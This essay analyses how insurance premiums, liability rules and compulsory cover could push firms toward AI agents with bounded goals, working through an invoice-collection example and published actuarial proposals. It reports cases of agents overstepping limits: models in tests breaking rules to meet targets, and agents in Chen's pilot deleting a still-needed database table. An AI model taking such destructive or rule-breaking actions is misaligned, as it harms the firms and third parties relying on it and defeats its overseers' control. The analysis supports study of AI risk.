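The table uses the earlier example of the firm that is liable for all the harm, and shows what the firm keeps after paying for insurance, the clerk and any uninsured harm. The premium is $20,000 whichever agent the firm uses, and the clerk costs $15,000 a year.

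| Insurance terms | Bounded agent | Open-ended agent | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent cover | $80,000 | $110,000 | Open-ended |
| Cover only if a clerk checks every letter | $65,000 | $95,000 | Open-ended |
| No cover for generative AI | $70,000 | $50,000 | Bounded |

The clerk reduces the open-ended agent's expected harm to $20,000, so the insurer breaks even before its expenses instead of losing $40,000. The firm still prefers the open-ended agent. Charging different premiums for the two agents could change that preference, but only if insurers can price the difference in risk.

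A blanket exclusion leads the firm to choose the bounded agent, even though it treats both agents identically. With neither agent covered, the firm must again pay for any harm itself, which restores the incentive that liability would create without insurance. Insurers can therefore encourage bounded goals without having to recognise them.

This works only if the firm knows that it has lost its cover. If the insurer revised a definition and nobody at the firm noticed, the firm will still choose as though it had silent cover. The firm must also be able to pay for the harm, and a small firm may be unable to pay a $6 million claim. Larger companies sometimes set up a captive, an insurance company that they own, to cover risks other insurers reject, and Fenwick suggests this for AI. A company with a captive still bears its own losses, so it still has a reason to prefer the safer agent.

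Losing cover does not make the firm stop using agents, since either version still earns it money. Worry about AI failures seems to slow companies without stopping them. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, but they also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. Neither figure isolates the effect of insurance. Insurers have more influence where a customer or lender requires a firm to be insured, but a policy that excludes AI might satisfy a contract that requires only general liability cover.

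An insurer that excludes harm caused by a firm's agent also has no reason to require logs or regular tests of it. Under negligence, the uninsured firm could then keep no records and still choose the open-ended agent, as in the earlier example, even though it would pay any damages itself.

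## Whether insurers can price the difference

Suppose an insurer covers all the harm the invoicing firm's agent causes, and half of the insurer's customers use bounded agents while the other half use open-ended ones. The insurer needs $10,000 a year to cover a bounded agent and $60,000 to cover an open-ended one, leaving aside expenses and profit. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone the average, $35,000. The table shows what the firm keeps after paying its premium.

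| Premium | Bounded agent | Open-ended agent | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 for either agent | $65,000 | $95,000 | Open-ended |
| $10,000 for bounded, $60,000 for open-ended | $90,000 | $70,000 | Bounded |

The single premium removes the incentive because it stays the same whichever agent the firm chooses. It is also unlikely to last, because each firm gains $30,000 by switching to the open-ended agent, and once all have switched, the insurer must charge $60,000. Each firm then keeps $70,000, but would have kept $90,000 if they had all used bounded agents and paid $10,000.

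Separate premiums change the firm's choice only if they differ by more than $30,000. On a $60,000 premium, that is a discount of more than 50%. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers offer safety discounts of at most about 40%.

Sorting mistakes also narrow the gap in premiums. Suppose the insurer identifies 80% of each kind of agent correctly and charges each group its average cost. Firms then pay $20,000 for an agent labeled bounded and $50,000 for one labeled open-ended. On average, a firm pays $26,000 for a bounded agent and $44,000 for an open-ended one, and this $18,000 difference is too small to make it prefer the bounded agent. In this example, the insurer has to sort about 89% of agents correctly before the bounded agent becomes more profitable.

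### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues propose this schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from past claims, including those over similar mistakes by people, and from tests that attack the system. Probability is how often incidents happen per unit of use. Few claims records exist yet, so Trout and colleagues would estimate it from realistic tests. Exposure is the amount of use. Insurers usually approximate it by a company's revenue or size, but Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure AI use directly, for example by counting requests to the model.

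An open-ended goal could affect all three. In the table, which splits up the invoice example's expected harm, it affects exposure and probability.

| | Bounded agent | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: messages sent in a year | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Probability that a message causes a loss | 2% | 5% |
| Severity: average loss | $100 | $100 |
| Expected harm | $10,000 | $60,000 |

An insurer that measured exposure by the firm's revenue would miss the difference in the number of messages. If it charged every customer the same average rate, about $4.12 a message, the premiums would be roughly $20,600 for the bounded agent and $49,400 for the one without a stopping point. That gap is slightly too small to change the firm's choice. Charging by the message could therefore provide much of the incentive to choose a bounded agent without anybody reading the agent's instructions, at least where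 an agent without a stopping point sends many more messages.

To measure the probability of failure properly, the insurer has to test the agent with the instruction the firm uses. Trout and colleagues note that two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates because of their prompts and safeguards.

The system specification term adjusts the premium for features that seem to raise risk by an amount that is hard to measure. A surcharge on open-ended goals fits most obviously here, since an underwriter may already ask how open-ended the use is. But if the insurer has tested the agent with its real instruction, the probability term already includes some of the extra harm, and a full surcharge would count that part twice. A surcharge makes more sense for rare harm that the tests would probably miss.

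The last two multipliers, sector and accumulation loading, are the same for both invoice agents if they use the same model. The sector multiplier is higher where the stakes are higher, as in finance compared with stock control. The accumulation loading covers accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Dividing by one minus the profit margin then widens the gap between the premiums, which become $12,500 and $75,000 with a 20% margin.

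Trout and colleagues also suggest that model providers could eventually share data with insurers about how a customer's system prompts are structured, which tools its agent calls and whether human checks take place. An insurer with this data might notice a firm changing its agent's instructions from "stop after 60 days" to "maximise cash recovered" during the policy term.

### Pricing each job from its trace

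Xu and colleagues would price what an agent does on each job instead of charging a general rate for the product. Their unit is an episode, which is one customer, one task and one trace within a defined role. The role fixes the type of task, limits the agent's permissions and produces histories similar enough to compare. They chose this unit because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial company's live systems.

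Their software sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting. It then scores the action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The trace's overall score gives 60% weight to the average score of all actions and 40% to the average score of the riskiest fifth. Another formula turns this overall score into a probability of a claim.

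The expected claim is:

*L* = *p* · *v* · (1 − *ρ*) · E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

Here *p* is the probability of a claim, *v* is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, and *ρ* is the share that the customer keeps. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible, *C* is the policy limit, and E is the average over possible losses. For example, with a 10% chance of a $20,000 loss, a $5,000 deductible, a $50,000 limit, *v* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.2, the expected claim is 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.8 × $15,000, or $960.

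The premium adds a margin, *θ*, and a charge for the capital the insurer needs in case of very large losses:

*P* = (1 + *θ*) · E[*L*] + *λ* · CVaR₉₅(*L*)

CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and *λ* sets how much the insurer charges for it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that repairs date-handling code and then runs a migration on a live database. The expected loss is $6,453 and the CVaR₉₅ is about $18,327. With *θ* at 5%, *λ* at 0.3 and $50 for administration, the premium for this one job is $12,324.

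That task has a clear end, but one nearly irreversible action makes it expensive to insure. The published rules would be much less sensitive to the difference between the invoice agents. They give every external message the same default irreversibility, 0.80, whether it is a polite reminder or a false threat. Because the overall score is an average, a trace with 156 similar messages would score about the same as a trace with three. An insurer would have to add rules about the content of messages and how many each customer receives.

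### Why the method needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues prove that using information about customers and traces reduces the average squared pricing error by Δ, the variance in expected claims among customers with the same product. In the invoice example, the single $35,000 premium is $25,000 too high for half the firms and $25,000 too low for the others, so Δ is $25,000 squared.

An insurer must estimate those expected claims from past episodes, however, and its estimation errors could cancel the gain. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on the improvement, which holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

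improvement ≥ Δ − *K* · *B*² · *R*² · √((*d* log *n* + log(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of past episodes, *d* is the number of features used to describe each one, *B* is the largest possible claim, *R* limits the size of the feature values, and *K* is a constant. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the right-hand side becomes positive when *n* exceeds *B*⁴*R*⁴*d*/Δ².

A defined role keeps *d* finite, because *d* is at most the number of features recorded at each step multiplied by the maximum number of steps. With ten features, raising the maximum from 50 steps to 5,000 raises this limit from 500 to 50,000, so the insurer needs about 100 times as many episodes for the same guarantee. If nothing limits what the agent may do or for how long, the formula gives no finite number of episodes.

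The theorem does not rule out pricing an unrestricted agent. It gives an amount of data that is enough if episodes are independent and expected claims depend linearly on the features, and an insurer might manage with less. Xu and colleagues accept that one could compress an unrestricted agent's traces into a few features. But they object that a claims adjuster could not then check why a trace belonged in a particular price group, and a customer could not know which activities the premium covered. This practical objection seems at least as strong as the mathematical one.

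### What the experiments measured

Because there were no claims histories for agents, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 episodes for four types of customer. When every customer paid the same premium for the same product, the average pricing error was $17,700 an episode. Pricing from the trace and the customer's circumstances reduced the error to $569. Under the single premium, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 an episode, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

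These figures are weak evidence about real agents because of how the researchers generated the data. For each episode, the simulation drew a hidden probability of failure and used it to calculate the "true" expected loss. It then added noise to the same probability to produce the trace's risk features, so the trace was bound to contain good information about the loss. The experiment shows that the method can recover a relationship the researchers built in, but not that real traces contain one this strong.

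Real traces look less informative. On 5,000 coding runs, the trace score achieved an AUC of 0.637, meaning that when one run failed and another succeeded, the failed run had the higher risk score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A less transparent model trained on the sequence of tool calls reached an AUC of only 0.676.

An expert also reviewed the labels for 300 real traces and accepted 295 unchanged. But in the reviewed audit, the reasoning behind the loss was fully endorsed in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit supports their labelling rules but does not confirm the dollar amounts. They present their results as evidence about which policies work better, not as premiums to charge.

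The researchers' best-known result, a 72% reduction in CVaR₉₅ on 1,000 real coding traces, came from stopping or reviewing risky actions. Accurate premiums alone did not change the losses, because a premium only moves a loss from the customer to the insurer. The software intervened when the expected reduction in claims exceeded the cost of a review, which happened in 18.8% of episodes. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same protection but intervened in 51.3% of episodes. The losses in this test also came from the researchers' rules, not actual claims.

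Better measurement of risk does not always favour the bounded agent. If the $15,000 clerk checks every letter and the premium is accurate, the firm keeps $95,000 with the open-ended invoice agent, compared with $90,000 with the bounded one. If software could reduce the harm just as much by sending the clerk only the riskiest fifth of the letters, review would cost $3,000 and the firm would keep $107,000 with the open-ended agent.

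### A defined role can have an unlimited goal

Xu and colleagues say their method cannot price open-ended exploration, self-improving loops or agents that create new goals while they work. This does not necessarily exclude every open-ended agent, because an agent with an open-ended goal can still have a bounded role.

| | Defined role | No defined role |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded goal | Send approved reminders on listed accounts; stop after 60 days | Reduce unpaid invoices to $50,000 by any lawful method, then stop |
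| Open-ended goal | "Maximise cash recovered" with the same tools and accounts | "Make the firm as profitable as possible" |

The method could apply to both tasks in the left-hand column and to neither in the right-hand one. The open-ended invoice agent has one type of task and fixed permissions. If the firm also limits each run to 50 steps, the theorem applies to this agent exactly as it does to the bounded one. An insurer using Xu and colleagues' method would give firms a strong reason to narrow an agent's job and permissions, but would give them a reason to add a stopping point only if agents without one produced costlier traces.

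### Pricing each action in advance

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, would price each action before the agent carries it out. Whenever the agent proposes something with consequences outside the conversation, the software compares it with a safe default written into the contract, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the charge, or toll, as:

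toll = risk of loss if the agent takes the action − risk of loss if it takes the safe default

The software deducts a cautious estimate of the toll from a reserve of capital set aside for losses. If too little remains, it carries out the safe default or asks a person. Chen proves that if the estimates are high enough, the true tolls of the completed actions will add up to no more than the initial reserve. The probability of staying within the reserve is therefore at least the probability that the estimates are high enough.

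To compare different jobs, Chen sorts actions into seven classes: reading, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders. Sending a customer an email is in the last class. The Authority Frontier is a curve showing what share of the agent's proposed authority the software allows at each level of reserve. In a simulated refund department, allowing half of the proposed authority took 289 units of reserve. In database work it took 6,457, about 22 times as much, because a deleted table is much harder to reverse than a refund.

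Chen also tested three models on two database tasks. A small reserve prevented all the losses in 30 runs. With a larger reserve, two OpenAI models deleted a still-needed table in all five of their runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two. The instructions and permissions were the same, so an insurer might reasonably charge different premiums for different models. Chen describes this as a pilot, and neither task had an open-ended goal.

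The toll for sending a particular letter need not depend on why the agent wants to send it. An open-ended agent would still use up its reserve faster if it proposed more letters, provided the contract adds them up correctly. Under one version of Chen's rules, a $500 refund needed 675 units of reserve, but ten $50 coupons needed none because each counted as a small payment. Chen fixed this by basing the toll on each customer's running total, and proved that when the toll depends only on that total, splitting an action into parts cannot lower it.

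The same fix would help with the scheduling program that keeps putting unpaid invoices back on the list. Suppose the first 12 reminders to a customer each year are free and each later one uses $5 of reserve. Sending a customer 156 reminders in a year would then use $720, but would use nothing if the count restarted every week. With a yearly count, the reserve would eventually run out and the agent would have to stop or ask a person, even though its goal had no stopping point.

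A firm might try to avoid the charge by splitting the work among several companies or accounts. Chen warns that the no-splitting result doesn't cover this unless the contract links those companies or accounts. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is a follow-up on this kind of manipulation.

### Premiums tied to measured agency

Boddy and Joseph would base premiums on an agent's rigidity, independence and persistence, as measured by the probes they propose. The same technique would let a deployer raise or lower each quality. An agent that scored high on these qualities would cost more to insure in a sensitive industry unless the company added safety mechanisms.

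A surcharge on persistence could easily penalise the wrong agents, since a bounded agent can be persistent too. Boddy and Joseph suggest high persistence for agents that run critical infrastructure, because those agents need to be reliable.

A model's persistence may vary from task to task. Chen counted how many further actions with a toll each model proposed after its first refusal. On the table-deletion task, GPT-5.4 mini was the most persistent of the three models, averaging 2.0, and GPT-4.1 mini was the least, averaging 1.0. On a task to clean up old rows, GPT-4.1 mini was the most persistent, averaging 2.4, and GPT-5.4 mini was the least, averaging 1.2. With only five runs of each, the exact figures are uncertain, but an insurer would be unwise to use one persistence score for a model across all jobs.

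Permissions are easier to check. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) would make permissions and how much the agent does without approval main factors in the premium. An insurer would charge more for an agent that could make payments, contact outsiders or change live systems. This approach is probably the easiest to adopt now, but the two invoice agents have the same permissions, so an insurer would charge the same premium for both unless it also counted their messages or tested their behaviour.

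### Few claims and changing models

An insurer could ignore the agent's design and raise the premium after a year with many claims. This works well if the harm comes in small, frequent losses, because one year is enough to distinguish an agent that causes 600 claims of $100 from one that causes 100. But if the open-ended agent's $60,000 of expected annual harm comes from a 1% chance each year of a $6 million loss, 99% of the firms that use one will have no such claim in the first year, and about 90% will have none in ten years.

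A large insurer could learn faster by combining its customers' records. Among 1,000 firms with that risk, it would expect about ten large losses a year. But to learn anything about goals, it would have to record which firms had open-ended agents. Zhu recommends that insurers classify claims from the start by AI-specific causes, such as prompt injection or an autonomous decision error. They would also need to record whether the agent's task had a stopping point, which should cost very little.

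Old claims can also be a poor guide to the risk of new agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, though they call the data noisy. If the average loss had stayed the same, a premium per unit of use based on the 2023 rate would have been about five times too high by 2025. But the largest losses seem to be growing. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy.

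An insurer trying to encourage bounded goals needs to know the difference between the two agents' losses, which might change less than the overall level of losses. But in the workplace tests described at the start, some models almost never broke rules to meet a target, while others did so in most runs. The right surcharge for an open-ended goal could therefore be large for one model and close to zero for its successor. Retesting the agent whenever its model changes seems better than waiting for claims.

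### Who buys insurance at a single price

Adverse selection happens when customers know their own risk better than the insurer does and the riskiest are the most eager to buy. A firm that expects its bounded agent to cause $10,000 of harm may go without insurance rather than pay a $35,000 premium. As more of these firms leave, the insurer's average cost rises towards $60,000. Xu and colleagues simulated this process and found that low-risk customers left until mostly financial companies remained.

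This could help bounded agents. When the only available premium is $60,000, the firm keeps $70,000 with an insured open-ended agent but expects to keep $90,000 with an uninsured bounded one. It would choose the bounded agent if it could afford an occasional bad year.

A requirement to buy insurance could reverse this. If the firm's customers or lenders insist on cover and every insurer charges $60,000 for either agent, the firm keeps $40,000 with the bounded agent and $70,000 with the open-ended one. Boddy and Joseph suggest that regulators could require a minimum level of insurance. That would encourage firms to use bounded agents only if insurers charged less to cover them.

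Different prices also give firms a reason to lie. A firm could describe its agent as bounded, pay $10,000 for cover, then tell the agent to maximise cash and keep $120,000. The insurer could make the stopping point a condition of cover and check the logs after a claim. That would deter some firms, but if the insurer then refused to pay, the victims might get nothing.

### Refusal as a very high price

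Xu and colleagues recommend that insurers wait for narrower roles, explicit caps or public schemes before covering agents that create their own goals. An insurer that refuses cover must still recognise these agents, but it doesn't have to estimate how much harm they cause. Suppose it covers the bounded invoice agent for a $10,000 premium and refuses the open-ended one. The firm keeps $90,000 with the bounded agent and expects to keep $70,000 with the open-ended agent after paying for the harm itself. These are the same amounts as with accurate premiums for both agents.

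An extremely high premium would have the same effect, because the firm could decline it, and Xu and colleagues' formula can produce one. If the open-ended agent has a 1% chance of causing a $6 million loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of years is $1.2 million. With the same values of *θ* and *λ* as in the database example, the annual premium would be about $423,000. An insurer with many unrelated customers would need less capital for each and could charge less, but a firm earning $130,000 would probably still go without insurance.

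An insurer's refusal to cover the open-ended agent therefore costs the firm at most the harm it expects to pay for itself, plus what it would pay to avoid the risk. If the firm expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, it keeps $118,000 with the agent uninsured and has no reason to change.

Where a firm must have insurance to do business, insurers' refusal to cover an agent amounts to a ban on it, which is why Trout and colleagues describe insurers as potential gatekeepers. A ban would also stop useful open-ended agents. If the invoice agent earned $170,000, the firm could pay an accurate $60,000 premium and still be better off than with the bounded agent. An insurer that refused to cover any open-ended agent would deny the firm that option.

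Insurers that refuse to cover open-ended agents also receive no claims from them, so they can't learn what premium to charge. Trout and colleagues warn that exclusions leave the market with "no clear path to re-entry". An insurer could instead cover these agents up to a low limit, say $100,000. It would collect some claims data, and the firm deploying the agent would still have to pay for losses above the limit.

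## Deployers who cannot pay or cannot be found

If an insurer refuses to cover an open-ended agent, the firm must pay for any harm itself, but this matters only if the firm has enough money to lose. Suppose the open-ended invoice agent's $60,000 of expected yearly harm is a 1% chance of a $6 million loss, and the bounded agent's $10,000 is a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. The firm has $1 million, no insurance, and strict liability for whatever its agent does. Either loss would take the firm's entire $1 million, so it expects to pay $10,000 a year with either agent. That leaves it $120,000 with the open-ended agent and $90,000 with the bounded one. Victims of a $6 million loss would receive no compensation for the other $5 million.

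Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all the damages a court would award, so the unpaid part doesn't deter it. The problem depends on the size of each loss as well as the average. If the $60,000 came as 600 losses of $100, the firm could pay every claim and would choose the bounded agent.

### How limited assets weaken liability

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models an injurer who takes care that costs *x*. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as care rises, and an accident costs the victims *L*. The best level of care minimises the total cost:

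*x* + *p*(*x*) · *L*

An injurer whose assets, *A*, are smaller than *L* can lose only *A*. Under strict liability, an injurer who is indifferent to risk therefore minimises a smaller sum:

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *A*

An injurer with limited assets takes too little care, and one with very few assets takes none. Limited assets also affect whether an injurer undertakes an activity at all. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

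Negligence reduces the problem because an injurer who takes due care escapes liability completely, whereas under strict liability due care only makes liability less likely. Shavell proves that under negligence injurers start to take the best level of care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they could cause. The table applies this to the invoicing firm, assuming that a court would certainly find the open-ended goal careless and the bounded one careful. The open-ended agent is then worth the same to the firm under both rules.

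| Firm's assets | Open-ended agent, either rule | Bounded agent, strict liability | Bounded agent, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $120,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| $3.5 million | $95,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| $6 million | $70,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |

The firm prefers the bounded agent if it has more than $4 million under strict liability, or more than $3 million under negligence. If it has less than $3 million, neither rule changes its choice.

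These thresholds may be too high for an established business. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, objects that the basic model counts only the money a company has now and ignores its future profits and whatever it would lose by going bankrupt. If the owners of a firm with $1 million would also lose a business worth another $3 million to them, they have $4 million at stake, although victims could still collect only $1 million. But bankruptcy does not always end a business. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that bankruptcy protection is meant to help insolvent firms restructure and carry on.

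### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Ramakrishnan uses this difference to argue against strict liability for the worst harms AI could do. His example is a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of the harm | Cost to the developer under strict liability | Cost to everyone |
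|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society as a whole, but a strictly liable developer picks the basic one. Under negligence, if a court accepts the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer has a reason to adopt it, because spending $50 million to escape liability is cheaper than facing an expected cost of $60 million.

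On Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence does not give the developer enough incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime too, though he calls the incentive significant. If the court requires that regime, the developer must spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it does better by choosing the basic regime and being negligent. An accurate court would require the comprehensive regime, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. A court may therefore get a developer near insolvency to take more care by setting a lower standard. The developer would need about $30 billion in assets before it chose the comprehensive regime under negligence, and $37.5 billion under strict liability.

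He also argues that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following best practice gives them some protection from ruin. The lawyer cannot make that argument under strict liability, and people who may care less about the risk make more of the decisions.

One theoretical objection to this ranking is that strict liability can lead to more care than a negligence rule when care costs money, as *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds. Trout describes a related effect, in which safety is cheaper for a company that may go bankrupt because the company pays for it partly with money that would otherwise have gone to its victims. But he adds that the effect matters little when accidents are unlikely. In Ramakrishnan's example, it lowers the cost of the basic regime from $60 million to $59.9 million and does not change the developer's choice.

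A larger problem in the invoicing example is that negligence does better than strict liability only if victims can show what the agent's goal was and persuade a court that it was careless. If the firm has $3.5 million, victims need about an 86% chance of doing both for negligence to make it choose the bounded agent. If it has $5 million, strict liability makes it choose the bounded agent without this proof, while negligence does so only if that chance is above 60%. So negligence works better for firms with between $3 million and $4 million when victims have strong evidence, and strict liability is more dependable for richer firms.

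### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect the full damages after a disaster, but they could collect some of the money earlier. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil) proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, if that harm came from the same kind of risk as a possible catastrophe. The company would then pay early for liability it expects to escape.

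Weil wrote the proposal for catastrophes, but it also works in the smaller case of the firm that rents out freezers. Suppose the open-ended agent would cause the $6 million loss by wrongly switching off a large food warehouse. In 10% of years, it makes the same mistake at a corner shop and spoils $2,000 of food. The firm can pay only $1 million of the warehouse loss, which leaves $50,000 a year of expected harm unpaid. If the court adds $500,000 in punitive damages to each corner-shop case, the firm's expected payments rise by that $50,000 a year. The open-ended agent is then worth about $70,000 to the firm, so it chooses the bounded one.

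Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are common enough. The firm can't pay more than $1 million for a near miss either, so the damages change its choice only if the agent has a near miss in more than 3% of years. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a shorter account of the proposal, that it would not work well where companies expect few warning shots.

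Companies could also prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. The freezer firm might take corner shops off the agent's list and leave the warehouses on it. Weil would therefore allow these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A better rule about checking payments would pass this test, but removing the shops would not. To apply the test, a court would have to estimate the risk of an event that has not happened and how each precaution would affect that risk.

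Existing American law is another obstacle. According to Weil, punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that might have happened but did not. He thinks courts have the power to change both rules but that legislatures are more likely to do it.

### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover for the open-ended agent costs at least $60,000 a year, and $50,000 of that pays for losses the firm would not bear if it were uninsured. The firm keeps $70,000 a year with the policy and $120,000 without it. Shavell finds that even people who dislike risk buy no cover when their assets are below a certain level.

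If the law requires full cover and insurers charge accurate premiums, the firm keeps $70,000 with the open-ended agent and $90,000 with the bounded one. It now pays for the whole $6 million risk through its premiums, so it chooses the bounded agent. Weil would require companies that train or deploy advanced AI to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. He argues that this adds a more cautious decision-maker, because a company that underestimates its own risk still has to persuade an insurer to cover it.

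Compulsory insurance leads the firm to choose the bounded agent only if the required cover is large enough. Suppose the law requires $1 million. Either agent has a 1% chance of using up the whole policy, so even a perfectly informed insurer charges $10,000 for each. After allowing for the risk to its own $1 million, the firm keeps $110,000 with the open-ended agent and $90,000 with the bounded one. It would choose the bounded agent only if the law required more than $3 million. Trout, who works for the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, similarly warns against a "shallow" requirement that applies to many developers and deployers but sets cover too low for a catastrophe. He would prefer to require only a few major developers to carry large cover against catastrophic risks, which would leave out the invoicing firm.

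Compulsory insurance can also weaken a firm's incentive to choose the bounded agent. A firm with $5 million and no insurance chooses the bounded agent under strict liability, because it keeps $90,000 instead of $80,000. If the law makes it buy full cover at a single premium of $35,000 for either agent, the open-ended agent becomes more profitable again. The firm's own money is no longer at risk, and the single premium gives it no other reason to choose the bounded agent. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that must buy $1 billion of cover and then skips extra safety inspections because they don't affect its premium. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) confirms that such requirements improve incentives when insurers can observe care and weaken them when insurers cannot.

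Legislators could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Under strict liability, a $4 million minimum would make every remaining firm choose the bounded agent. But it would exclude a firm with $1 million that wanted to use the bounded agent and could pay for the worst harm it might do. According to Trout, the theory suggests that minimum asset requirements may work better when a company mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the size of the loss. In this example, the two agents differ in the size of the loss, which favours insurance.

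### What happened to small oil producers in Texas

Oil drilling provides some of the best evidence on compulsory insurance. In 2001 Texas began requiring drillers to buy private insurance for environmental damage that their own assets could not cover. Insurers set premiums according to each driller's ability to pay and safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used the state's administrative data to study the effects of the requirement.

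The American Economic Association reports that small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often in the two years after the change than in the two years before. Large drillers' behavior did not change meaningfully. The judgment-proof theory predicts this difference, since large companies could already have paid for the damage they caused. The comparison also makes it less likely that small drillers improved only because the whole industry did.

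Better drilling practices account for only part of the fall. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower finds that larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Some high-cost production ended altogether, and that production may have done more harm than good.

Trout cites this study as strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, along with *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* by Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), on dangers that may take years to produce a claim. Both are about environmental damage, and a well is much easier to find and inspect than an agent. The Texas result still suggests that if cover were compulsory, some small firms with open-ended agents might change the agent's goal or supervise it more closely. Others might give up the work to larger competitors, which might go on using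 open-ended agents with better records.

### If insurers refuse open-ended agents

Compulsory insurance gives insurers influence over firms that liability fails to deter, such as the firm with $1 million. That firm would not buy a policy voluntarily, so an insurer's refusal would not otherwise affect it. When insurance is compulsory, refusal makes the open-ended agent illegal to use, and the firm must choose the bounded agent or stop using agents.

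Insurers may not use that influence to favour bounded agents. Trout expects that insurers facing catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI will refuse cover, charge more than 10% of the policy limit, or add exclusions that make the policy nearly worthless. At 10% of the limit, the requirement would end the use of both invoice agents. A $6 million policy for the open-ended agent would cost $600,000 a year, which the firm could not afford, and a $1 million policy for the bounded agent would cost $100,000, which is everything that agent earns.

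If the law requires only that a firm have liability insurance, an insurer could sell the firm a cheap policy that excludes harm from open-ended agents. The firm would comply with the law, keep its open-ended agent and remain judgment-proof. To prevent this, the law would have to say which losses a policy must cover.

A judgment-proof firm also has more reason to lie to its insurer about its agent's goal. A richer firm would worry that the insurer would discover the lie and refuse to pay. The firm with $1 million has less reason to worry, because if it lies, it pays only the bounded agent's $10,000 premium and keeps $110,000 from the open-ended agent, even if the insurer is certain to refuse. Legislators could make insurers pay victims first and then recover what they can from the dishonest firm. This would not deter the firm much, but it would give the insurer a strong reason to check the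 agent's instructions during the year instead of after the loss.

### Start-ups, shell companies and individuals

New companies are likely to be judgment-proof even when investors value them highly, because much of their value lies in software and skilled staff, which creditors can't easily sell. Trout thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay an unexpected $20 billion in damages, about as much as he thinks insurers could cover, but that many start-ups probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have raised the money from investors. His figures date from 2025, when OpenAI expected its yearly revenue to more than triple to $13 billion, so the largest developers can probably pay more now. A start-up that sells or runs a debt-collection agent has far less money.

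A wealthy company can deliberately make itself judgment-proof by running its agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Suppose an invoicing firm with $10 million sets up a subsidiary with $50,000 to run its agent. The subsidiary expects to pay only $500 a year in damages with either agent, so it keeps $129,500 with the open-ended one and $99,500 with the bounded one. Shavell notes that American states generally don't require a new company to have a minimum amount of money, and that Kentucky had dropped its $1,000 minimum.

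Courts can sometimes hold the owners of a company liable for its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. If the parent had to pay in full, the open-ended agent would again be worth $70,000 and the bounded one $90,000. Shavell explains that extending liability to another party reduces risk only if that party has money at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent company that writes its subsidiary's instructions meets both conditions, but an investor with a small share of a start-up may have no control over its agent.

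Individuals are harder to reach. Someone with $20,000 in savings can download an open-weight model, tell it to make as much money as possible and leave it running. Damages above $20,000 don't affect this person's choice, and there may be no company monitoring them. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) warns that people who misuse AI will often be unable to pay, and that insurance requirements would be especially difficult to enforce on users of open-weight models. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people with too little money to lose, since they may still fear prison. That could deter fraud, but it would be harsh on a hobbyist who merely worded the agent's goal badly.

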